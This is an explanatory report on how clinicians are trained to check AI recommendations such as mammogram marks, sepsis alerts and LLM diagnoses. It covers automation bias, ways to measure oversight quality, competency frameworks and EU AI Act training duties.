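# Training Clinicians to Oversee AI Recommendations, and Whether Recorded Training Improves Oversight

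## What does it mean to oversee an AI recommendation well?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, warn staff about patients who may be getting worse, and suggest diagnoses. In most of these uses, the software produces an AI recommendation, which is any output a clinician may accept, change or reject, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a marked region on an image. Hospitals rely on the clinician's decision to stop the software's mistakes from reaching patients. Laws, accreditors and employers increasingly call for clinicians to take training for this job and to document that they took it. It is harder to establish whether the training makes clinicians better at catching wrong recommendations, because that requires a way to measure how well they catch them.

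### What there is to check

Some of the strongest evidence on tools that read images comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in diagnosis, including the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms (breast X-rays) or to the usual double reading. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Many such tools outline and score suspicious regions. A radiologist can check an outlined region quickly by looking at it, but checking the rest of the image means reading it in the ordinary way.

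Risk alerts pose a different problem. The Epic Sepsis Model warns that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals began using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor or nurse who receives an alert can examine the patient and look at the test results. But clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, and cannot judge how a model performs across a population. The hospital has to do that part of oversight, however careful its staff are.

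Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind ChatGPT and similar products, give the clinician something closer to a finished opinion. In a randomized trial that Sánchez also discusses, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some using only ordinary reference sources and others also using GPT-4. Median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so that physicians cannot easily tell when to accept the advice, though the trial did not test this. The models' fluent wording probably makes that judgment harder. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, describes their confabulations (confident statements with no basis in fact) as easy to overlook.

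### Automation bias

Researchers worry most about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking, even against contrary evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which a clinician acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a clinician misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A doctor would make a commission error by following an LLM's advice to start HIV drugs too early in a patient who also had a cryptococcal infection. The same article cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

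Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both errors in a single experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was plainly dangerous for that patient. In a third of the cases, the software flagged the dangerous medicine. In another third, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In the rest, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm over a safe one.

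The students missed the dangerous medicine 49% of the time without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% with the misleading version of the software. The false alarms also led them to withhold a safe medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. Correct alerts prevented many mistakes, so a clinician who ignored the software would also put patients at risk.

For counting purposes, an AI's silence is a recommendation. When an AI image reader leaves a cancer unmarked, that amounts to a wrong recommendation that nothing is there, and a radiologist who finds the cancer anyway has rejected it.

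### Detection, false rejection and override

Oversight quality means how well a clinician rejects wrong AI recommendations while still accepting right ones. Describing it requires both the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the clinician rejects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of right recommendations the clinician rejects. Hospitals may find it easier to obtain the override rate, the share of all recommendations the clinician rejects, because they can calculate it from computer logs without knowing which recommendations were right.

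Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. Clinician A accepts all of them. Clinician B rejects 7 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. Clinician C rejects 16 at random, on average 1.6 wrong ones and 14.4 right ones.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 0 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 90) | 0 | 9 | 14.4 |
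| Detection rate | 0% | 70% | 16% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Override rate | 0% | 16% | 16% |

B and C look identical in the log, but B catches seven in ten errors, while C does no better than chance and rejects more good recommendations than B does.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

override rate = *w* × detection rate + (1 − *w*) × false rejection rate.

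For B this gives 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16. Many other pairs of rates would also give 0.16, and the result depends on *w* too. If B used a tool that erred only once in 100 recommendations, B's override rate would drop to about 11% with no change in B's judgement. A perfect overseer of the sepsis alerts would override 88% of them. Sánchez proposes override rates only as an exploratory indicator to study alongside clinical audit. A rate near zero may come from uncritical acceptance, an accurate model or a run of easy cases.

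Researchers often report figures with the same weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their first answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right. Thirteen of the experiments measured whether people accepted wrong advice, but only eight measured whether they rejected right advice. Without that second measure, a method that only made people more suspicious could look like a success.

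Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's task as one of signal detection. The idea comes from the psychology of perception, where a person tries to pick out a faint signal against noise; here the signal is a faulty output. The approach separates how well a person can tell wrong from right from how ready that person is to object in general. The usual measure of the ability is d′ ("d-prime"). To get it, one converts both rates to z-scores, which are distances from the middle of a bell curve, and subtracts:

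d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate).

For B this is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. For C it is zero, as it would be for anyone who rejects at random, however often. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same method to acceptances, counting it as a hit when right advice is accepted and a false alarm when wrong advice is accepted. B's score is the same either way.

Good oversight depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on ability. Clinician A accepts 10 wrong recommendations and rejects no right ones, while clinician B accepts 3 wrong ones and rejects 9 right ones. A makes fewer mistakes, 10 to B's 12. B does better only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.3 times the harm of rejecting a right one (9 more right ones rejected, divided by 7 fewer wrong ones accepted). That seems likely when the choice is between a missed cancer and an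 unnecessary second look. But if a tool's errors are mostly trivial and its good advice is urgent, B's caution could do more harm than good.

Good oversight also depends on what the clinician does after rejecting a recommendation. If the question has only two answers, such as whether to call a woman back for more tests, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers. Suppose an LLM suggests pneumonia for a patient who has a blood clot in the lung, and the doctor rejects pneumonia but settles on heart failure. The doctor has detected a wrong recommendation, but the patient still has a wrong diagnosis. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter measure, relative self-reliance, under which a person gets credit only for rejecting wrong advice and also reaching the correct decision.

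A clinician who notices an AI's error and knows the right answer may still be unable to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore separates monitoring from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to stop or change what the system does. Training may help clinicians notice faulty output, but it can't give them more time to intervene in a busy clinic.

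### Two experiments with mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the usual starting point for measuring how far specialists fall short of good oversight. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These were seeded errors, wrong recommendations that researchers insert on purpose to see whether the user catches them.

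| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who chose the correct category despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected that suggestion, so the last column gives a minimum detection rate. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since some readers may have rejected the suggested category and chosen another wrong one. The middle column implies a false rejection rate of roughly 20% in every group. More experienced radiologists were therefore much better at handling bad advice, though experience made almost no difference to how they handled good advice. Even the most experienced group, who averaged over 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist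 Accuracy on Mammogram*, got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily led to choose a more serious category than the true one.

These figures probably don't carry over to an ordinary clinic. Thirty per cent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The study also compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but included no unaided readings, so part of the gap may reflect how difficult the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were.

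A newer study addressed that last problem and used a commercial product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026; full paper in *Radiology*, July 2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, while they read 60 mammograms. The readers went through the cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks on the screen. The researchers deliberately included cases the AI had got wrong, among them 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had marked as suspicious.

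On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Out of 14 cancers, that is a drop from about ten found to five or six. These are omission errors by readers who had mostly shown six weeks earlier that they could see the cancer.

The false marks had the opposite effect. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software had placed three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked unaided, but only two did so when they could see the AI's marks. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. These readers did not simply follow the AI, as the 2023 experiment might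 lead one to expect. An experienced reader can examine a marked area and disagree with the AI, but has no specific finding to check when the AI marks nothing.

The eye-tracking data are harder to interpret. For cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47 without AI. Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), see this as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. But the rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half, so reduced search can hardly be the whole explanation. Lyell and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people examined all the information they needed and still followed the machine, an effect called "looking but not seeing". The mammogram readers may have done something similar.

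This is a pilot study with ten readers and one vendor's software. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and the readers had little experience with such a tool. They all read the cases unaided first, but that order is unlikely to explain the result, since any memory of the first reading should have helped on the second.

AI tools for detecting breast cancer are right more often than they mark the wrong place or miss a cancer. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the software has marked the right place, but could lead radiologists to look away from the cancer when it has marked the wrong place or nothing at all.

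AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists who saw the AI's answer before giving their own followed a wrong answer in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they read the case first and then saw the AI's answer, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 34%. Both figures are well below the failure rates in the 2023 study, but the tasks and seeded errors differed. None of these papers gives a hospital a figure for its own staff.

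### Attendance, learning and performance

Training might have any of three results. Clinicians may attend a course, which is documented in a training record. This is a stored entry showing that a named person completed a given course or assessment on a given date. They may also learn something, such as what an omission error is or which patients a tool handles badly, and a test before and after the course could measure this. Or they may perform better at work, which means their detection rate rises without a matching rise in false rejections.

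The prescribing experiment gives some reason not to read each of these as a sign of the next. The students would typically have had training in safe prescribing by that stage of their degree. Lyell and colleagues also told them beforehand that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check against the drug reference built into the system. Despite having the relevant knowledge and a way to use it on the same screen, they missed most of the dangerous medicines that the software failed to flag. Because every student received the warning, the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without it. The effect of fuller training on automation bias needs to be tested in separate trials.

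Performance at work is also the hardest of the three to observe. A signature on a report doesn't show it because, as Sánchez notes, a clinician can meet a demand for human review by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. A laboratory test with seeded errors is better evidence, but participants may be more alert than they would be at the end of a long shift. Calculating a detection rate from real cases requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, including the ones everybody accepted. Taib and colleagues could do this because they had pathology results for their cases or, where those were missing, three years of follow-up.

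## What are clinicians taught about AI?

Training for clinicians who work with AI has two parts. AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI systems do, where they fail and what risks they pose. EU law has its own definition of the term. Role-specific training is tailored to a person's job and the AI tool they use. A doctor might learn in medical school that image-reading software can miss cancers, and later learn in a radiology department which cancers that department's software tends to miss.

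### General knowledge and knowledge of one tool

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to teach clinicians a tool's intended use and known limitations. Its advice includes when to rely on the tool, when to question it, and how to intervene if the output conflicts with clinical judgement. *Training and Workforce Development* (2026), a chapter in an online guide for academic medical centres, also covers how to record AI use in a patient's notes. The table sorts these topics and a few related ones by layer, with examples.

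| Topic | General AI literacy | Role-specific training |
|---|---|---|
| How the tool produces its output | An LLM generates likely text and can state falsehoods fluently | Whether this chatbot searches medical sources before it answers |
| The data behind it | A model may do worse on patients unlike those in its training data | Which hospitals and patient groups supplied the data for this tool |
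| Known failure modes | Software can miss a problem as well as raise a false alarm | Which findings this note-writing tool tends to leave out |
| Scores and confidence values | A high score is not proof | What a score of 35% means on this product, and which score triggers an alert |
| When to distrust it | People check less carefully when a tool is usually right | The conditions or patients on which this tool does badly |
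| Documentation | A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note vouches for it | Where in the record to state that the tool contributed |
| Faults | Staff should report output that looks wrong | Whom to tell, and how to work while the tool is off |

A general course can teach the information in the middle column. The information in the right-hand column has to come from the vendor or the hospital's own checks, and clinicians may never receive it. AHRQ acknowledges that clinicians may get a new tool with little explanation. It suggests that they ask how accurate the tool is, whether anyone has tested it on diverse patients or measured its effect on clinical outcomes, and in which situations it becomes less reliable. If nobody can answer, AHRQ suggests that they watch the output closely and tell colleagues and hospital leaders what they see.

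Scores need the most explanation. The mammography software in the earlier example gave a suspicion score of 35% to a mark on a normal breast. A number like that might be a probability of cancer or only a position on the vendor's own scale. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 35 of every 100 patients given a 35% risk turn out to have the disease. Some models rank patients correctly by risk but give probabilities that are far too high or too low. A clinician who doesn't know this may take a score to mean a one in three chance of disease when the true chance is one in fifty.

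*Training and Workforce Development* mainly emphasizes failure modes. It gives the example of ambient scribes, which draft notes by listening to consultations and omit negative findings (such as "no chest pain") more often than they invent findings. According to the chapter, image-reading AI tends to do worse on rare presentations, and clinicians who know these patterns oversee a tool better than those who know only its overall accuracy. That last claim is plausible, but the chapter cites no experiment comparing the two groups.

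Knowing where a tool's errors cluster also doesn't tell a clinician which suggestions are wrong. If a tool is wrong for 30% of patients with a rare presentation, a clinician who learns this and rejects every suggestion about them will discard seven correct suggestions for every three wrong ones. The knowledge helps only if it prompts the clinician to look more closely at the patient, and if doing so can show whether the suggestion is right.

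General courses also cover privacy. *Training and Workforce Development* calls the use of consumer chatbots with hospital data "shadow AI" and treats it mainly as a training problem. It cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer in which 57% of healthcare professionals had encountered or used unauthorised AI tools. Hospitals have good reason to teach clinicians to protect patient data, but a clinician can complete a course on it without practising on any wrong AI recommendations.

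### The competency frameworks

Lists of what clinicians should know about AI are fairly recent. HealthITAnalytics' *Researchers Outline AI-Related Clinical Competencies for Health Professionals* reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center looked for one, found none, and drafted their own after interviewing 15 experts from across the US. Several organizations have since produced frameworks, which differ in their intended audience and in how much detail they give about the work.

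Nix, Onisiforou and Painter (2022), in *Developing healthcare workers' confidence in AI*, wrote for the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, a training body that has since become part of NHS England. They reviewed the literature and interviewed health workers, developers, regulators and academics, then sorted the workforce by what people do with AI, whatever their profession or seniority:

- Shapers set national policy, regulation and guidelines.
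- Drivers lead decisions about what a region or hospital buys and how it introduces it.
- Creators build and test the tools.
- Embedders install the tools, evaluate them and monitor them.
- Users work with the tools in patient care.

One clinician can hold several of these roles. Nix and colleagues recommend foundational education for the whole workforce, covering basic AI literacy and the technology's limits and risks, followed by advanced education that varies by role. They also recommend training the users of each product when the hospital introduces it. For Users, Health Education England's *Advanced AI education for specific workforce archetypes* focuses advanced education on how people interact with AI and how AI affects clinical reasoning, which would include automation bias. It also asks that Users learn to explain AI results to patients, and that courses differ by profession and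 by setting, such as emergency and planned care.

*Training and Workforce Development* describes a four-tier model adapted from Ng and colleagues (2023). Most doctors and nurses are consumers, who use a tool for its intended purpose. They need to know what it does, what its known limitations are, how to identify outputs that deserve scepticism, and how to document AI-assisted work. Translators, such as a clinician who helps a department choose a model, must also be able to read performance reports and bias audits. Developers need formal training in machine learning and statistics. Governors, the executives and board members accountable for AI risk, are trained to question vendors and to recognise a governance failure before it harms a patient.

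In the United States, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) has developed a national set of AI competencies for everyone from students to practising physicians. AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* describes how a working group drafted them from a literature review, then revised them through focus groups and a modified Delphi process, in which experts comment over several rounds to reach agreement. They cover core AI concepts, the ethical, legal and professional implications of AI in care, and the ability to use AI, evaluate it and collaborate on it with colleagues and data scientists. The AAMC aimed to release the final report in autumn 2026. It intends the competencies for designing courses and giving learners feedback. AAMC's *New and Emerging Areas in Medicine Competency Series* states that they are not for high-stakes assessment or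 accreditation, so they have no AAMC pass mark.

A separate list for teachers, *AI Competencies for Medical Educators* (2025), has more basic items. It comes from CGEA, a group of medical educators within the AAMC. The list begins with four competencies that a teacher could meet without seeing a clinical tool fail: defining AI terms, describing the statistical properties of AI, comparing generative AI with other kinds, and recognising that LLMs involve human intervention.

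The English framework comes closest to describing how clinicians should recognise and handle wrong output at work. Health Education England's *Defining the archetypes* uses the example of tri-X, a fictional product that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. Radiographers and radiologists who use it must identify situations in which it may be prone to error, override it where appropriate, switch to a fallback procedure if it fails, and report suspected errors. The AAMC's project description refers more broadly to evaluating AI technologies. *Training and Workforce Development* sets the strictest standard of proof, calling for training that names specific failure modes and requires clinicians to demonstrate that they can recognise them. The tri-X list leaves users to judge when an override is appropriate, so a radiologist could agree with every item and still have no way of knowing whether the software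 has ranked a particular X-ray too low.

### What one sepsis alert requires of three people

The division of work in the tri-X example also fits a sepsis alert. About 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. For a model with that record, about 12 of every 100 alerts are right. If those 12 patients are a third of everyone with sepsis, another 24 have sepsis but no alert.

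The ward nurse, who sees the alert first, needs to know how to respond, such as by taking fresh vital signs and looking at the patient. The nurse should know that most alerts will be false and, just as important, that the absence of an alert is weak evidence of safety, since twice as many septic patients go without an alert as with one. The nurse also needs to know how to call a doctor about a sick patient the software has not flagged, what to write in the record, and where to report an alert that makes no sense. The nurse can do all this without knowing how the model was trained.

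The prescribing physician has to decide whether to start antibiotics, and so needs to know what the alert adds to the evidence at the bedside. Part of that depends on the ward. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the share of those patients whom the model flags, and *f* the share of other patients whom it flags by mistake, then

share of alerts that are right = *p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

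Suppose a sepsis model alerts for 33% of patients who have sepsis and 18% of those who don't. About 12% of its alerts are right on a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis, compared with about 31% in a unit where 20% have it. The physician also needs to know which data the model uses. If they include clinicians' own orders, such as blood cultures, the score may rise because a colleague already suspects sepsis, in which case the alert is not an independent second opinion.

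Health Education England would call the person who monitors the tool an Embedder. This might be a data scientist or a nurse with informatics training, who must learn to find out what happened to every patient, including those who never triggered an alert, because otherwise the 24 missed cases would go unnoticed. The Embedder also compares the results with the vendor's claims, breaks them down by ward and patient group, and watches for drift, a change in performance as patients or hospital practices change. Lowering the alert threshold would catch more sepsis but cause more false alarms, and the Embedder has to be able to show clinical leaders both figures. The nurse's and the physician's training depends on this work, since neither can learn how often the alerts are wrong until someone has measured it.

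### How health systems deliver the training

Hospitals combine short modules with practice on the tool. TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* describes the approach at three large US health systems. NYU Langone Health runs a new tool in the background for months, then shows its alerts to a small group of physicians, who judge whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. It includes the results in the training for everyone else. Mayo Clinic asks the clinicians in its pilots whether their colleagues will need hands-on sessions or just a worksheet. Vanderbilt places "champions", clinicians who already know the tool, beside their colleagues on the day it goes live, so that anyone with a problem has help nearby.

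Vanderbilt also lets clinicians practise in a simulated version of the record system. Colin Walsh, a physician and informatics researcher there, points out that the simulation is limited because trainees have an hour set aside and know why they are in the room, while on the ward their pagers go off and people tap them on the shoulder. At NYU Langone, clinicians can try out new models on de-identified patient data at "prompt-a-thons" and bring questions to AI office hours.

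Clinicians whose employers offer less training can take short courses. The American Medical Association (AMA) offers a case-based continuing education series on evaluating, implementing and overseeing AI. Courses vary greatly in length. Researchers in Pakistan, for example, gave physicians 20 hours of AI training before testing them. *Training and Workforce Development* recommends a required module for each role within 90 days of a programme's launch and every year after, with completion logged in the hospital's learning system. It also suggests giving each department's champion one or two protected hours a week.

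Teaching material about AI goes out of date quickly. According to the chapter, a module written around GPT-4 in early 2023 was outdated within six months. Stanford Medicine revises its content when the models change materially instead of waiting for a yearly review. Mayo Clinic awards small credentials that certify AI literacy as of a given date. Many senior clinicians trained before LLMs existed and now have to teach a subject they never studied.

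These health systems judge whether training worked largely by adoption. Mayo Clinic counts repeat uses of a tool after 90 days, asks clinicians about their experience and reads their requests for technical help. At NYU Langone, clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how much each factor had contributed to the alert. Paul Testa, NYU Langone's chief health informatics officer, presents this as a success. It may be one, but this override rate would also fall if the explanations had persuaded clinicians to accept wrong alerts.

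### How many clinicians have had any training

The share of US and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to a survey that the AAMC conducts with the association of osteopathic medical colleges. However, Hill's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* cites a 2026 national survey from a JMIR journal in which 31.6% of US medical students reported any formal AI content in their training, while 88.7% used ChatGPT. Hill gives no sample size or sponsor for that survey, so its results deserve some caution.

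Both numbers could be right. A school counts as including AI even if it offers only one lecture that few students attend, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that provision ranges from optional lectures to required courses. Students who enrolled before their school added AI training may also graduate without it. Stanford has made the training compulsory, so its students cannot skip it, according to WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025).

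These surveys leave out qualified clinicians, who do most of the overseeing. WBUR cites an AMA finding that two-thirds of physicians use AI in some capacity, and reports that many new doctors say they have had no training in it. In November 2026, the American Academy of Nursing (2026) and the US Council of Medical Specialty Societies announced that their reviews of nursing and medicine had found practice ahead of education in AI readiness. This judgement about the professions does not measure how many clinicians have taken a course. The two bodies are offering $10 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, to at least ten groups that will design joint training for doctors, nurses and others.

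### Self-ratings, knowledge tests and observed tasks

*Training and Workforce Development* warns against relying on people's own ratings of how much they know, which are the easiest way to assess a course. It reports that healthcare workers' self-rated competence exceeds their measured performance by 30 to 54 percentage points, but does not cite the studies behind that range. The three instruments it names, including the Meta AI Literacy Scale, are self-rating questionnaires, so they could not have measured performance. Self-ratings and test scores also have different units, since rating oneself 80 out of 100 is not a prediction of getting 80% of test questions right. The warning is still sensible, because someone who is sure of recognising a scribe's mistakes has less reason to reread the note.

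A knowledge test is harder to game, and can show whether a nurse knows that the sepsis model misses most cases, but not whether the nurse will act on that knowledge on a night shift. A test given at the end of a course would also miss any later loss of knowledge. *AI-PACE* (2026), a proposed framework for teaching AI throughout a medical career, describes the gains from courses in single specialties as short-term successes and warns that the knowledge may decay rapidly unless later teaching reinforces it.

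Watching clinicians do the task comes closest to measuring oversight. In its advice on curricula, the AAMC calls for practical scenarios that test whether learners can use AI in a clinical decision while recognising its limitations. A radiologist, for example, could read a set of images with errors planted among the AI's marks, while an examiner counts both the errors caught and the correct marks rejected. Such a test takes more work than a questionnaire, because someone must collect cases with known answers and decide what counts as rejecting a suggestion.

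### Supervisory reasoning and DEFT-AI

Two recent proposals would make checking AI output a separate subject in medical training. Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter published the newer one in the medical journal *JAMA* on 14 October 2026. *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει την Ιατρική*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, summarises their argument. They worry about "never-skilling", in which young doctors who rely on AI too early skip the reasoning that develops independent judgement. One remedy they propose is teaching supervisory reasoning, the ability to assess an AI's diagnosis or treatment plan independently, recognise possible inaccuracies, and decide whether to accept the recommendation, change it or look for more clinical data.

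They describe supervisory reasoning as resting on two skills, metacognition and calibrated trust. Metacognition means noticing and correcting one's own thinking. Calibrated trust means relying on AI more or less depending on the tool, the clinical use and how severe the consequences could be. The proposal addresses both halves of oversight quality because it aims to reduce unjustified rejection of AI recommendations as well as uncritical acceptance.

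Clinicians can use a tool's average accuracy to judge how much checking it needs, but they need medical knowledge to do the checking. Calibrated trust can easily be misread as trusting a tool in proportion to its accuracy. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and a clinician accepts 90% of its recommendations, choosing at random which to reject. This clinician catches one error in ten on average, which is no better than chance, like clinician C in the earlier table.

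Burk-Rafel and Wachter want trainees to practise continually both with and without AI, and to work through simulated cases with built-in errors. They also want assessments that separate the trainee's contribution from the algorithm's. Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine in New Jersey takes a similar view of clinical notes. Charles Binkley, who directs AI ethics at its parent health system, told Becker's Hospital Review that an ambient scribe should not write a student's first note, because writing it teaches the student to reason.

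DEFT-AI, the older proposal, is a conversation between a supervisor and a trainee who has used AI on a case. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed it in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025), citing a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement, according to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*. The supervisor asks what prompts the trainee used, how they verified the output, and how the AI's suggestion changed their approach to the diagnosis. The supervisor also asks how the trainee thinks the AI reached its answer, to test whether they understand the tool's limits and biases.

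Abdulnour described to WBUR a case of his own that shows the kind of reasoning these questions are meant to draw out. A patient on a ventilator tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia, and the team wanted to switch to a narrowly targeted antibiotic. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same result months before, and wondered whether the test was picking up the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, and it replied that a false positive was possible and cited sources. He read the whole answer and looked at the references before telling the team to keep the broad antibiotics. The patient improved, and later tests supported the decision. But Abdulnour already doubted the result before he opened the software, and a trainee without that doubt might not have thought to ask.

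The supervisor also teaches the trainee to judge the tool and the individual answer separately. Hospital scorecards can help with judging the tool. For the answer, the review by Abdulnour and colleagues recommends the usual steps of evidence-based medicine: ask a question, acquire the evidence, appraise it, apply it and assess the result. It suggests prompting the model to reason step by step, partly so that clinicians can evaluate its logic. But the review also describes LLMs as unpredictable black boxes with little transparency in their reasoning. The steps a model prints may not be how it reached the answer, and they also have to be checked.

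The trainee may then need to work differently with AI on the next case. For complex or uncertain cases, the review recommends what it calls centaur mode, in which the clinician gives the AI low-risk, well-defined tasks such as summarising data and keeps the high-stakes decisions. In cyborg mode, the clinician works out an answer with the AI, which is efficient for routine work but carries more risk of automation bias.

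Abdulnour and colleagues built DEFT-AI from more than 70 earlier publications rather than from a trial showing that trainees who have these conversations catch more errors. DEFT-AI also needs a supervisor with the time to hold the conversation and enough knowledge to probe the answers. Some trainees will know the software better than their teachers, and the review advises those teachers to say so and work through the uncertainty with the trainees.

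## What do laws and regulators require?

Hospitals have mostly chosen for themselves whether to run the courses and simulations described so far. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers most industries, now requires them to support their staff's understanding of AI. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, describes the EU as the first jurisdiction to place such a duty on organisations across the economy. Elsewhere, clinicians' training in AI depends mostly on professional standards, device labelling and voluntary guidance.

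### A hospital's duties under the AI Act

The Act divides most duties between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. A hospital that buys software to read mammograms is a deployer. Many of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices. In rough order, the hospital must:

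1. Support the AI literacy of everyone who uses AI on its behalf (Article 4). This covers every AI system, including chatbots, and people who are not employees, such as agency nurses.
2. Work out which of its systems are high-risk. The remaining steps apply only to those.
3. Use each system according to the provider's instructions (Article 26(1)).
4. Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need (Article 26(2)).
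5. Monitor the system, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to endanger patients, and report serious incidents immediately (Article 26(5)).
6. Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the hospital controls them (Article 26(6)).
7. Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work (Article 26(7)).

A hospital becomes a provider, with much heavier duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as sorting emergency patients.

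The third step could improve role-specific training. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state a high-risk system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for specific groups of patients. This information is much of what a trainer would need to explain a particular tool's weaknesses.

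### How the literacy duty changed

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. From February 2025, organisations had to do their best to bring their staff's AI literacy up to "a sufficient level", but the Act did not define "sufficient".

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed removing this duty from organisations. The Commission and the member states would foster AI literacy instead, according to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus*. In its published answers about the proposal, the Commission described the existing duty as unspecified and said that organisations using high-risk systems would still have to train their staff.

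The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree to the change. They kept a duty on organisations but weakened it, and added the supporting role that the Commission had proposed for itself and the member states. According to AKOS (2026), the Slovenian regulator, they adopted the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July.

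| Article 4 | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's duty | Take measures to ensure, to its best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| People covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI on its behalf | The same |
| Factors to consider | Their knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected | The same |
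| Level each person must reach | Not specified beyond "sufficient" | The organisation need not guarantee any specific level |
| Role of public bodies | None under this article | The Commission and member states must support organisations, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations |

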